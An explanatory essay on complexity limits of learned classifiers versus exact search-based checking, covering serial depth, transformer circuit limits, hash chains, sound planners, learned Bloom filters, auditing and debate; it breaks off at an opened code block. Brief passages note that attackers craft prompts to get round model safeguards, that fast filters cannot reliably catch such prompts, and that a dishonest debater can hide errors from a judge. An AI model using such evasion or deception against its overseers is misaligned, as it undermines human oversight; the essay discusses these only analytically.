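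Turing-completeness alone doesn't establish that predicting Rule 110 has no shortcut. The automaton might need so many steps to simulate another computer that even a large shortcut wouldn't speed up the original computation. In the first proof of Turing-completeness, the simulation took exponentially longer than the computation it imitated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster simulation and used it to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

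A P-complete problem belongs to P, and a simple procedure translates every other problem in P into it. Liu and colleagues give the standard example, finding the output of a diagram of logic gates from its inputs. The natural method evaluates the gates in order, since each one depends on the results of earlier ones. If many processors working at once could predict Rule 110 in very few successive steps, they could also solve every other problem in P that way. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

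Even if they are right, P-completeness excludes only very large savings. "Very few" steps here means at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. Neary and Woods's proof doesn't rule out a method that needs a thousand steps instead of a million.

A problem that looks sequential may still have a shortcut. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a million times and asks where each cup ends up. Following the cups one shuffle at a time takes a million steps. But any two successive shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle, and because five cups have only 120 arrangements, a table with 14,400 entries covers every pair. With enough processors, one can combine the shuffles in pairs, repeat with the results, and finish in 20 rounds. Liu and colleagues use an algebraic form of this problem to illustrate a weak kind of seriality. The number of rounds still grows with the number of shuffles,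 so no fixed number of layers is likely to suffice for every length, but in practice a large network can easily handle 20 rounds.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees with no unproved assumption that some computations have no large shortcut. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) describes the theorem, which states that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have more time. For example, there are problems that a computer can solve in about n³ steps on an input of length n, but that no program can solve in n² steps.

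The proof constructs a problem that no fast program can solve. It goes through the fast programs one by one, runs each on an input chosen for it, and defines the correct answer for that input as the opposite of what the program returned. Every fast program therefore gets at least one answer wrong. A somewhat slower program can solve the problem by running the fast ones and reversing their answers. This construction gives no information about Rule 30, or about any check that somebody would want to run for its own sake. It remains a conjecture that Rule 30 has no shortcut, supported mainly by the fact that nobody has found one.

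### The argument against a fixed-depth classifier

What limits a classifier here is serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another however many processors are available. The argument goes as follows:

1. Some verdicts depend on a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the chain gets longer as the input does.
2. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a bounded number of successive steps, whatever the input.
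3. Therefore, once inputs are long enough, the network must get some verdicts wrong.

Liu and colleagues try to show that long chains are common. They compare an easy sudoku, in which a solver can fill many blanks independently, with a hard one in which each blank depends on the others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no reasonably sized circuit can solve it with a depth limited to some power of the logarithm of the input's length. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

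The hypothesis assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, which is widely accepted but unproved. It also claims that problems of practical interest are among them. For physics, the argument is that colliding billiard balls can imitate a computer, so predicting their motion in general must be as serial as computing. For mathematics, Liu and colleagues point out that solving a school word problem involves calculations that depend on one another, much like a diagram of logic gates. This makes arbitrarily long word problems serial, but real ones have only a handful of steps.

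They also cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck on four sets of mathematics questions. With the same number of tokens, models did better writing one long chain of reasoning than taking a vote over several shorter ones. This is more direct evidence that serial steps matter in practice, though it doesn't measure how many steps the questions require.

The claim about fixed-depth networks is better supported. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and tests whether the count reaches a set number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve at constant depth, meaning that the longest path through the circuit does not grow as inputs get longer. The number of gates may grow, but only up to a fixed power of the input's length.

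Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of bits in each of its internal numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. On an input of 2,048 tokens, 11 bits are enough to identify any position, but a number of about that length cannot hold the whole input. The network therefore has to spread its work across positions and do it in parallel. This parallelism also lets developers train transformers at large scale, so Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design equally easy to train will have similar limits.

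In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe a transformer classifier that takes in the whole input, applies a constant number of layers, converts the result into a probability, and accepts if the probability is at least one half. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no such network can solve a P-complete problem exactly for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples of P-complete problems include deciding whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P either, but it is a safer assumption than the one behind the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, because it would hold even if every problem in P had a fairly shallow circuit, as long as some of those circuits had to get deeper with longer inputs.

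Two results together give a limit that needs neither assumption. Le and colleagues quote a theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal that an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer's single pass over n tokens in roughly n² steps. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems solvable in n³ steps are beyond every program that runs in roughly n² steps, so they are also beyond any fixed transformer in one pass. However, these are artificial problems constructed for the proof, and the limit applies only to a single network that must handle every input length. Limits are much harder to prove if a developer may design a new network for each length. Kolaitis and Sengupta write that proving them for classifiers would also settle questions about constant-depth circuits, which would be a technical breakthrough.

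"Must err" is also a weak claim. It means only that some long input gets the wrong verdict, without specifying how many do or how long they are. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their results do not rule out practical transformers that solve hard problems of moderate size.

### A million rounds of a hash function

The argument is strongest for computations designed to have no exploitable structure. A hash function converts any text into a random-looking string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one letter of the text changes about half the bits. Suppose an output consists of a starting text and the claim that applying the function a million times, each time to the previous result, gives a string whose first bit is 1. The search-based check is to repeat the whole computation, which takes an ordinary computer about a second.

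An idealized hash function shows why a shortcut is unlikely. It tosses 256 coins to choose the result for each new input, then keeps that result permanently. The answer depends on the coins tossed for the last round's input, and the only way to find that input is to go through the 999,999 rounds before it. Anyone who skips rounds can only guess the answer, and will be right half the time. Real hash functions are short, fixed programs, and nobody has proved that they lack shortcuts. But cryptographers have searched the widely used ones for much smaller departures from randomness than a shortcut of this size.

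A developer could still try to train a classifier. At one second per label, running the rounds for 10 million starting texts would take one processor about four months, or a thousand processors about three hours. Roughly half the labels would be 1. With the usual training penalty, a network that can't tell correct claims from incorrect ones does best by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. Any threshold then accepts them all or rejects them all. The network might memorise the labels of its training texts, but that would not help with new ones.

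In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) proves a related result about pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from random bits. Suppose an efficient model assigns probabilities to the possible strings and fits the generator's output at least as well as a model that treats all strings as equally likely. Fortnow shows that the two models must then be almost identical.

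Fortnow's theorem does not fully fit the hash example. His seed is hidden, whereas the classifier sees the starting text, which determines the answer. But the classifier lacks serial depth. Fortnow puts the depth of frontier models at about a hundred layers, and the verdict depends on a million rounds. Expecting the classifier to do no better than chance therefore means assuming that the rounds have no shortcut, which Fortnow's theorem does not prove.

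### Hard problems with easy inputs

Few outputs that people want to check resemble a million rounds of hashing. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues against drawing practical conclusions from hardness theorems. Gwern is disputing the claim that complexity theory will prevent AI from having large effects on the world, but several of the essay's points also apply to classifiers.

Gwern observes that hardness proofs usually concern methods that work on every input, give exactly the best answer and run fast even in the worst case. Dropping any of these requirements can make a problem manageable. People have found the shortest possible tour of as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had come within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length for a tour of 1,904,711. SAT solvers are programs that decide whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once, a standard example of a problem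 that is hard in the worst case. People still use them routinely in computer security and theorem proving.

Approximation is less helpful for verdicts than for routes. A delivery company loses almost nothing if its route is 0.05% too long, but a classifier that misjudges 0.05% of proofs is completely wrong about each of them, and the user doesn't know which ones they are.

How well a method performs also depends on who chooses its inputs. Gwern's example is Quicksort, a method of sorting lists that is usually faster than merge sort but much slower in the worst case. An attacker who can choose the list can force the worst case and overload the system. A network could likewise be reliable on programs that ordinary developers write but unreliable on programs written to fool it.

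Liu and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a problem can be inherently serial in general even though a parallel method handles most instances that occur in practice, and that an approximate parallel solution may be accurate enough to use. Fortnow goes further, treating tolerance of error as a source of machine learning's power. He quotes the networking researcher James Kurose, who says that the Internet works so well because it doesn't have to. Engineers never required it to guarantee delivery, which let them build something more robust. Fortnow argues that models can similarly capture far more complex behaviour because nobody requires them to be completely accurate. A classifier used for a check that must be exact would lose this advantage.

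### Extra steps at the time of checking

The limit on serial steps applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for each token, with the earlier tokens as input, so its serial depth grows with the length of the reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain depends on how fast the number of written steps grows with the input's length. If it grows logarithmically, the model gains little, and P-complete problems probably remain out of reach. If it grows linearly, the model becomes strictly more powerful. If it grows polynomially, the model can solve every problem in P.

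Le and colleagues proved that transformers can always solve more problems if given enough additional steps. Specifically, r^(1+ε) steps are enough to solve some problems that r steps are not, for any r at least as large as the input's length and any positive ε, however small. For instance, a transformer can solve some problems in about n^1.01 steps that none can solve in n, where n is the input's length. A simpler argument, based on how efficiently transformers and ordinary computers can simulate each other, shows only that r⁹ steps solve problems that r steps cannot. Le and colleagues narrowed this gap by padding inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same amount of work smaller relative to the input's length.

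Such an evaluator is no longer fast. Liu and colleagues calculate that a 96-layer model can read 32,768 tokens in 96 successive steps, one per layer, but needs 3,145,728 steps to write that many. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the full power of written reasoning probably requires more passes than is practical for a large transformer. To settle the hash claim, a model would have to write millions of tokens to do what an ordinary program does in a second. It would do better to write that program and run it, which would mean carrying out the search-based check. Fortnow counts running code as another way for models to gain depth.

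Repeated passes do not always add serial depth. Diffusion models refine noise into an output over many passes. Liu and colleagues proved that if the underlying network is limited to TC⁰ and the output has a fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model solves only problems in TC⁰, even with unlimited passes. A verdict has a fixed size, so this kind of refinement would not give a classifier the missing serial steps.

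Whoever produced the output can supply the steps instead. If the hash claim comes with all the intermediate results, a verifier can check in parallel that each one follows from the one before it. With a million processors, this takes about as long as one round. The list of results serves as a certificate that removes nearly all of the serial depth but leaves the total work unchanged. Similarly, a verifier with all the rows of Rule 30 can check every cell separately. The case against shortcuts is therefore much stronger for outputs that state a conclusion without the working. A network that checks the working still has to get every check right, because one false step can change the final bit.

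### Work stored during training

A network's weights can also store results computed before the input arrived. In Rule 30, a cell's colour depends on 21 cells ten rows earlier, so a table with 2²¹ entries, about 2.1 million, can replace ten serial steps with one lookup. Covering fifty rows at once would take 2¹⁰¹ entries, about 2.5 × 10³⁰, far more than any computer can store. Liu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in networks, where removing depth can require an exponential increase in width.

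Fortnow compares a model's weights to what complexity theorists call advice, which is extra information that may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. The largest models have about a trillion parameters and accept inputs of about a million tokens, so the advice's size is between the square and the cube of the input's length. After months of training, these models run in seconds or minutes.

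The usual theorems leave out advice, the stored work on which amortisation relies. Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel only if a simple program can generate the circuits that solve it. Without this condition, they explain, a small circuit could hide the exponential-time computation needed to find it. The condition makes sense in a theory of parallel computing, but it excludes advice. Most computer scientists doubt that a practical amount of advice would let shallow circuits solve P-complete problems, but this is another unproven assumption.

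Storage helps most when the same inputs, or similar ones, come up again. If only a thousand known texts could ever appear in the hash example, the developer could run the billion rounds once for each, store the thousand resulting bits, and look up every later answer. The stored bits would be useless for an unfamiliar text, because the result for one text gives no information about the result for another. But new programs and proofs share many parts with old ones, so a network that has learned from past checks can use some of what it learned.

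### Checking text against written principles

Some hardness results also apply to text. Some developers have a model judge text against a list of written principles, a method called constitutional AI. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether a system can verify that it has interpreted such principles consistently. In Young's formal model, every ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out certain combinations of meanings.

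In the paper's example, "helpful" can mean providing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Providing what users request is incompatible with not recording conversations, because good responses need the conversation history. Correcting misconceptions requires "helpful" to mean serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, so these principles have a consistent interpretation. Fifty such terms would have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

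Young proves that deciding whether any consistent interpretation exists is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. Young turns every variable into an ambiguous term and every condition into a constraint, so a consistent interpretation exists exactly when the original conditions have a solution. Checking a proposed interpretation is easy because it takes only one pass through the constraints. Young concludes that a system that responds quickly to complex principles cannot be verifying them completely.

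That conclusion is too strong. It assumes that P and NP differ, and that the principles form a hard case. A list of a few dozen principles might well be easy for a SAT solver. The theorem is also about whether the principles fit together, which doesn't depend on the text under review. A developer could settle that question once, keep the interpretation, and use it for every text. The remaining task would be to decide whether a particular text breaks a particular principle, which Young's model doesn't represent.

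Young responds to the objection that typical cases may be easy by arguing that safety depends on the worst case. Attackers look for inputs on which verification fails, as people already do when they write elaborate prompts to get around a model's safeguards. This is a good reason to distrust average scores. But the difficulty in the theorem comes from the principles, which the developer writes, so Young's argument holds only if the attacker's text can add enough ambiguity. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) deal with attackers more directly in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter can reliably detect the prompts that lead to harmful outputs if it runs much faster than the model.

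As a partial remedy, Young suggests writing principles that behave more like Horn clauses, which are if–then rules in which known facts lead to a definite conclusion that may then trigger another rule. A program can follow these consequences in order without searching through combinations, which avoids the exponential work. But the steps still form a serial chain. Deciding whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent is P-complete, and Merrill and Sabharwal list it among the problems that a one-pass transformer cannot solve exactly for long inputs if TC⁰ is smaller than P. An ordinary program would check such rules quickly, but a classifier could still fail when the chain is long.

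## The view that a classifier should guide a search but not certify its result

A classifier that cannot follow a long chain of rules to its end may still be good at picking which chain to follow. People who hold the third view would use it only to guide the search, and would use an exact procedure to check the result. A classifier error would then slow the search but would not let a wrong output through, as it could if the classifier certified results.

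AlphaGo's formula for choosing moves shows roughly how much time bad guidance can add to a search. An unvisited move scores c × P × √N, where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits to the position. Take c as 1, count an unvisited move's value as 0, and suppose the best alternative keeps scoring about 0.6. If the network gives a winning move a probability of 0.1, the search tries it after about 36 visits. If the network badly underrates the move and gives it 0.001, the search needs about 360,000 visits. With no limit on visits, the search would eventually try the move because √N keeps growing, but a search that stops after 1,600 simulations never does, so in practice bad guidance can also make a search miss the right answer.

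### Chess engines and proof checkers

Stockfish uses its network throughout the search. Where a line stops, the network's estimate becomes the line's value. Earlier in the line, the estimate helps determine whether to search further. The network is small, and because a move changes only a few squares, the engine can reuse most of the previous calculation. At the end of a line, the search plays out pending captures before it settles on a value, so it doesn't rely on the network in the middle of an exchange, where Shannon's point count went wrong. If a line ends in checkmate, the rules determine its value and the engine doesn't use the network. Engines can also look up positions with seven or fewer pieces in tables computed backwards from the end of the game.

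A chess engine therefore certifies a win only when every defence leads to mate or to a won position in the tables. It chooses most of its moves using network estimates partway down the tree, and the fortress game showed that these estimates can be wrong even after a very long search. Players accept this because they don't need proof that a move is good.

Formal mathematics separates guiding the search from certifying the result more cleanly. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. The numbers are 2m and 2n, and the proof needs a number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k. A network might propose k = mn, which the checker rejects, and then k = m + n, which it accepts. The part of Lean that does the final check is small enough for people to inspect and rewrite independently. Unless that part has a bug, it won't accept a false step, whatever the network proposes.

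Good proposals matter because proofs, like games, branch at every step. With 20 plausible steps at each of ten stages, a blind search has about 10 trillion sequences to try. If the right step is always among the network's top two, the search needs to try at most 1,024. But if the right step ranks third at even one stage, a search limited to the top two finds no proof until somebody widens it.

### When deeper search corrects an evaluator

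Search can correct a bad estimate if it reaches positions where the rules of the game decide the result. Suppose a value network gives the player a 0.9 chance of winning from a position that is in fact lost. After one visit, the average for the move leading there is 0.9. If the next nine simulations through that move all reach the end of the game and the player loses each one, the average drops to 0.09 and the search turns to other moves.

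The training method Jang describes on the Dwarkesh Podcast relies on the same correction. Late positions in Go are nearly decidable because so little of the game remains. A network learns to judge them from games that programs have played to the end. Search then uses these judgments to evaluate positions in the middle of the game, where it is hardest to tell who is winning. Jang says that training can even start from random play, and that 50,000 random games on a 9×9 board are enough for a fairly good value network.

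Suppose the nine extra simulations stop early, at positions with the same misleading feature as the first. The network returns 0.9 each time, so the average stays at 0.9 and the search has ten evaluations supporting its mistake instead of one. This can happen in Jang's example of programs that always resign early. The value network's errors about late positions spread up the tree and draw visits away from good moves that the policy network recommended. If the policy network is then trained to match the visit counts, it will learn the errors too. Jang's remedy is to forbid resignation in about a tenth of the training games, so that the value network is always trained on some real results.

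Random errors can also accumulate. A search that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick positions that the evaluator overrates, as repeated sampling against a flawed evaluator does. Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some artificial games, looking further ahead makes a program's choices worse. This doesn't happen in every game, since chess programs generally improve when they search deeper. But searching more is safe only when some of the search reaches known results rather than estimates.

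### Language models and sound checkers

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue for the same division of labour with language models. The model proposes a solution, outside programs test it and report any faults, and the model uses those reports in its next attempt. The programs must be sound, meaning that they never accept a wrong solution. Kambhampati and colleagues cite two mathematical systems that already work roughly this way, FunSearch and AlphaGeometry, in which a language model makes guesses and a symbolic program evaluates them.

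Their own evidence comes from planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a target. Every action has preconditions, such as that nothing is on top of the block to be picked up. A program called VAL checks a plan by going through its actions in order, testing each one's preconditions and confirming that the last action reaches the goal. GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of these puzzles. With VAL checking its plans, a language model solved 82% within 15 rounds. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions, the model with VAL solved only about 10%. The names don't affect VAL's checks, but the model seldom guessed a workable plan. VAL therefore ensured that accepted plans were correct, but the number of puzzles solved depended on the model.

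In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could check its own solutions to planning puzzles, arithmetic puzzles, and problems that involve colouring a network of points so that no two linked points match. In almost all of these domains, self-checking made the results worse, and further rounds made them worse still. GPT-4 often rejected correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones. With a sound checker, performance rose substantially in every domain.

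In one control, they removed all feedback and asked GPT-4 the same question again until the checker accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain. The improvement evidently came much less from advice about the model's mistakes than from having a reliable checker to determine when to stop.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues reply in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) that self-checking works if the prompt is good enough. They prompted the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, test them, and write out the resulting state. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with Stechly and colleagues' planning results for comparison.

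| Study and puzzle | Model | No check | Self-check | Sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues, Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | GPT-4 | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| Stechly and colleagues, Mystery Blocksworld | GPT-4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Bohnet and colleagues, Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Bohnet and colleagues, Mystery Blocksworld | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
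| Bohnet and colleagues, Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Bohnet and colleagues, package delivery | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Bohnet and colleagues, hard grid navigation | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

These results refute the strong claim that language models cannot usefully check their own plans. On the two smaller Blocksworld sets, the model took a majority vote over five self-checks and either matched the sound checker or came within about two points of it. The gap was wider with more blocks and on the hard navigation puzzles. A much smaller model, Gemma 2, gained nothing in Blocksworld.

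A sound checker also adds more than the percentages show. If VAL accepts none of the plans, the user knows that the puzzle remains unsolved, whereas self-checking usually fails by accepting a wrong plan, which the user then receives labelled as correct.

In tests on Blocksworld puzzles with three to seven blocks, the full step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. When the researchers left out the puzzle's rules and the instructions for checking each action, and asked only for a reasoned verdict, accuracy ended at 57.5%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from making the model write out a check of each action against the rules, as VAL does. This is a search-based check carried out by a language model, so the result gives little support to a classifier that reaches its verdict in one pass. The check also uses far more computation than VAL, with about 14 model calls per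 puzzle in the version with five votes.

Bohnet and colleagues published in December 2025 but used models from October 2024, so newer models may well do better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that it still failed on harder puzzles and often produced incoherent plans for puzzles with no solution. Sound checkers helped it more than they seemed to help earlier models. In some domains, however, a smaller model with a checker did as well or better at lower cost. Better models do not make a sound checker redundant when one exists and runs in a fraction of a second.

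Kambhampati and colleagues accept language models as judges of style, and they note that developers can train a model to verify plans if they give up the guarantee of soundness.

### The learned Bloom filter

In one kind of database, a classifier gives many of the final answers, yet the system guarantees that it will never report a listed item as unlisted. The system builds on the Bloom filter, a compact record of a set such as the addresses of known phishing sites. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each listed address, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look up an address, the program finds its positions and answers "listed" only if all of those bits are 1. Suppose one listed address sets bits 3 and 7 and another sets bits 2 and 9. An unlisted address with positions 3 and 9 will then cause a false alarm. But the filter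 never misses a listed address, because no bit is ever reset to 0.

*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017) puts a classifier in front of a smaller backup Bloom filter. If an address scores above a threshold, the system immediately reports it as listed. Otherwise, it checks the backup filter. Before using the system, the developer runs the classifier on every listed address and stores the ones it misses in the backup filter, so the system never misses a listed address, however poor the classifier is.

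In a test with 1.7 million phishing addresses, the classifier missed 55% of them, too many for it to be used alone. It still saved memory as a first stage, because the backup filter had to store only the addresses the classifier missed. With a target of 1% false alarms, the whole system needed 1.31 megabytes, compared with 2.04 for an ordinary Bloom filter. With a target of 0.1%, the classifier missed 76% and the memory saving fell from 36% to 15%.

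The guarantee doesn't extend to false alarms. Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026), in *How to Train Your Filter*, give the overall rate as

f_m + (1 − f_m) × f_b

where f_m is the classifier's false alarm rate and f_b is the backup filter's. With both at 0.5%, the total is just under 1%. Improving the backup filter can never bring the total below f_m, because nothing checks the classifier when it answers "listed".

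The classifier's false-alarm rate also depends on what people look up. Mitzenmacher (2019), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching*, imagines a list of 1,000 numbers below a million, half of them between 1,000 and 2,000. A classifier might learn to answer "listed" for that whole range, which also contains about 500 unlisted numbers. If people look up unlisted numbers at random from the full million, about one in 2,000 causes a false alarm. If they look up only unlisted numbers below 100,000, about one in 200 does. The paper's own figures, which include the backup filter's false alarms, are somewhat lower, at 0.04% and 0.22%. An ordinary Bloom filter has the same expected rate for any set of lookups chosen without knowledge of its hash functions.

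Sabale and colleagues found that learned filters had up to 100 times fewer false alarms than the alternatives when lookups resembled the training data. The learned filters lost this advantage when lookups changed over time or came from an attacker, and they were up to 10,000 times slower. Adaptive filters, which contain no trained model but correct themselves after each false alarm, had up to 1,000 times fewer false alarms under attack.

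The guarantee against misses is possible because the developer has the complete, finite list. Nobody has a list of every faulty program or false paragraph, so a developer who screens new outputs can't find the classifier's misses in advance.

### Screening and auditing

Suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad. A full check takes 100 units of computation per output, and a classifier pass takes 1. The developer runs the classifier on all 1,000 outputs and fully checks only the 100 that it flags, which takes 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 units, compared with 100,000 for checking everything. The full check catches 45 bad outputs among those flagged and clears the other 55, which are good, so the classifier's false rejects do no lasting harm. The remaining 900 outputs pass without a full check, and 5 of them are bad.

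The share of bad outputs has fallen from 5% to about 0.56%. In practice, the developer wouldn't know this figure and would have to estimate it by fully checking a random sample of the outputs that passed. If 0.5% of them were bad, the chance of finding no fault in n checks would be 0.995ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 598. The developer would therefore need about 600 checks without a fault to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.5%.

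These audits would use 60,000 units, which is most of the saving. The audit would also probably fail here, as it should, since 5 in 900 is slightly more than 0.5% and 600 checks would typically find three or four of the five. A batch of only 900 needs fewer checks, about 405, because each one removes a noticeable part of the batch.

Auditing makes more sense at a larger scale, because the number of audits needed doesn't grow with the number of outputs. For a million outputs from the same source, full checks would take 100 million units, while screening would take 11 million and 600 audits would add only 60,000.

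Even a successful audit doesn't certify any particular output. If 900,000 outputs pass, an error rate just under 0.5% allows almost 4,500 bad ones. Reducing the bound to 0.05% requires auditing about 6,000 outputs and finding no bad ones, and the bound holds only while new outputs resemble those in the sample. That may be fine for training data, but it would be a poor basis for releasing software in which a single fault could be disastrous.

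### Certificates and debate

Most of the computation in screening goes to the full checks, so a faster exact check can help more than a better classifier. If a check took 1 unit of computation instead of 100, the classifier would be wasteful, because checking everything would take 1,000 units and screening first would take 1,100.

A certificate can reduce the computation needed for verification in this way, and a network can write one without anybody having to trust the network, because the checker rejects the certificate if it is wrong. Certificates can also support claims that something doesn't exist, like the claim that there is no 16-clue sudoku. When many SAT solvers report that a list of conditions has no solution, they also write a proof that a much simpler program can check. But the proof may be very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to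 settle a problem about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

Debate avoids writing out the whole proof. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to judge models that know more than the people judging them. Two models argue for opposite verdicts, and a judge decides between them. For example, one model might claim that White can force mate within five moves by each side. With 20 choices at every turn, an exhaustive check would cover about 10 trillion lines. In a debate, one model names White's moves and the other picks the replies that it expects to refute the claim. The judge only checks whether the resulting line of ten moves ends in mate. If both models play perfectly, that outcome settles the claim. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can decide every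 problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

They also tried debate with a classifier as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. With randomly chosen pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and with pixels chosen by two competing programs it was right 88.9% of the time. This is a large gain, but the judge was still wrong about one image in nine.

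Debate provides a weaker guarantee than a formal proof because it depends on the critic's skill. An incompetent critic can miss the one reply that refutes a false claim, so the judge accepts it, whereas an incompetent proof writer only fails to get a true claim accepted. Researchers who studied debates between people also found that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater knew it was wrong but could not find the error.

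### Outputs with no exact check

One objection to this view is that many outputs, such as essays and business strategies, have no exact check that a program could run to establish that they are good. Kambhampati and colleagues grant this, and say that claims of successful self-checking often come from such tasks, where it is hard to tell whether the criticism helped. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds that the lack of a sound checker makes it easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic.

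Part of an output may still be checkable. Kambhampati and colleagues used separate programs to check travel plans against requirements such as the traveller's budget. With the best earlier prompting method, GPT-3.5 Turbo had met all the requirements in only 0.7% of cases. With the checkers, it did so about six times as often, but the great majority of requests still had no acceptable plan. Some requirements, such as a varied choice of attractions, were matters of common sense that someone had to turn into rules, and a plan could pass all of those rules and still make for a bad holiday.

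Even VAL guarantees only that a plan works according to the actions and preconditions people have written down. If the description of a delivery problem omits a closed road, VAL will accept a route that uses it.

For the parts of an output that no rule covers, a developer has to choose between a classifier and human judges, who also make mistakes. The advice to leave certification to an exact procedure doesn't help with that choice, which depends on how often each is wrong and which outputs each gets wrong.

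## Coarse outcomes and exact details

Which outputs a classifier gets wrong depends partly on what decides the verdict. Some verdicts follow from a broad feature of the case, so most small changes don't affect them. Others depend on every detail, so a single change anywhere can reverse them. People who expect networks to replace search tend to cite examples of the first kind, while people who think search is unavoidable tend to cite the second.

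In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel observes that each extra day of a weather forecast takes about ten times the computing resources, because small disturbances grow, and he would expect the same of Go. Jang agrees about predicting the exact future board, since a single stone can upset the whole prediction. Yet people can often tell who is going to win. Who wins is a summary of many possible futures, much as a forecaster needs to know where the hurricane is but not the exact wind speed 6,000 feet above a particular point.

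Patel contrasts this with a hash function, which is just as sensitive to small changes but, if it works as intended, has no large-scale structure for a value network to learn. Predicting its output is like predicting the exact board position 100 moves from now. Jang thinks this is right, though he says it is outside his expertise and notes that cryptographers have never proved that fast approximations are impossible.

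The difference depends on how many changes to the case would leave the answer the same. The size of the answer doesn't explain it, because the truth of the claim about a million rounds of hashing and the winner of a game of Go are each a single bit.

Jang's description is also better suited to forecasting how a Go game between two particular players will end than to finding the true value of a position. An average over possible futures is a good way to make that forecast, but the true value isn't an average, because one good reply can refute a move that wins against all the others. The forecast and the true value agree in many positions, but they may differ in a ladder, where one stone on the far side of the board can decide whether the capture works.

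### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

Physicists can make "broad feature" exact by coarse-graining. They group the small parts of a system into blocks, keep only a summary of each block, and check whether the summaries follow a law of their own. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this on the 256 simplest cellular automata, the family that includes Rules 30 and 110, in their 2004 paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

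Call the original automaton A, and let P be a summary that replaces each block of N cells with one cell and loses some information on the way. The attempt succeeds if there is another automaton B such that

P(A^(Nt)(a)) = B^t(P(a))

for every starting row a and every number of steps t. The left side runs A for N × t steps and then summarises the result. The right side summarises the starting row and runs B for only t steps. If the two sides always agree, anyone who wants only the summary can forget about A.

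To test a summary, a computer works out what N steps of A do to every possible group of three neighbouring blocks. If two groups have the same summary but lead to blocks with different summaries, the test fails, because B would need two results for one input. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every way of summarising blocks of up to four cells as black or white. Blocks of four can be summarised in 65,534 ways, excluding the two that give every block the same colour, and blocks of five in more than four billion.

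Rule 146, which produces a seemingly random pattern, is one of their successes. Under this rule a white cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are. Take blocks of three, and count a block as black only if all three of its cells are black. Three steps of Rule 146 then amount to one step of Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black and white cells never change. For example, with the summaries on the right:

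```
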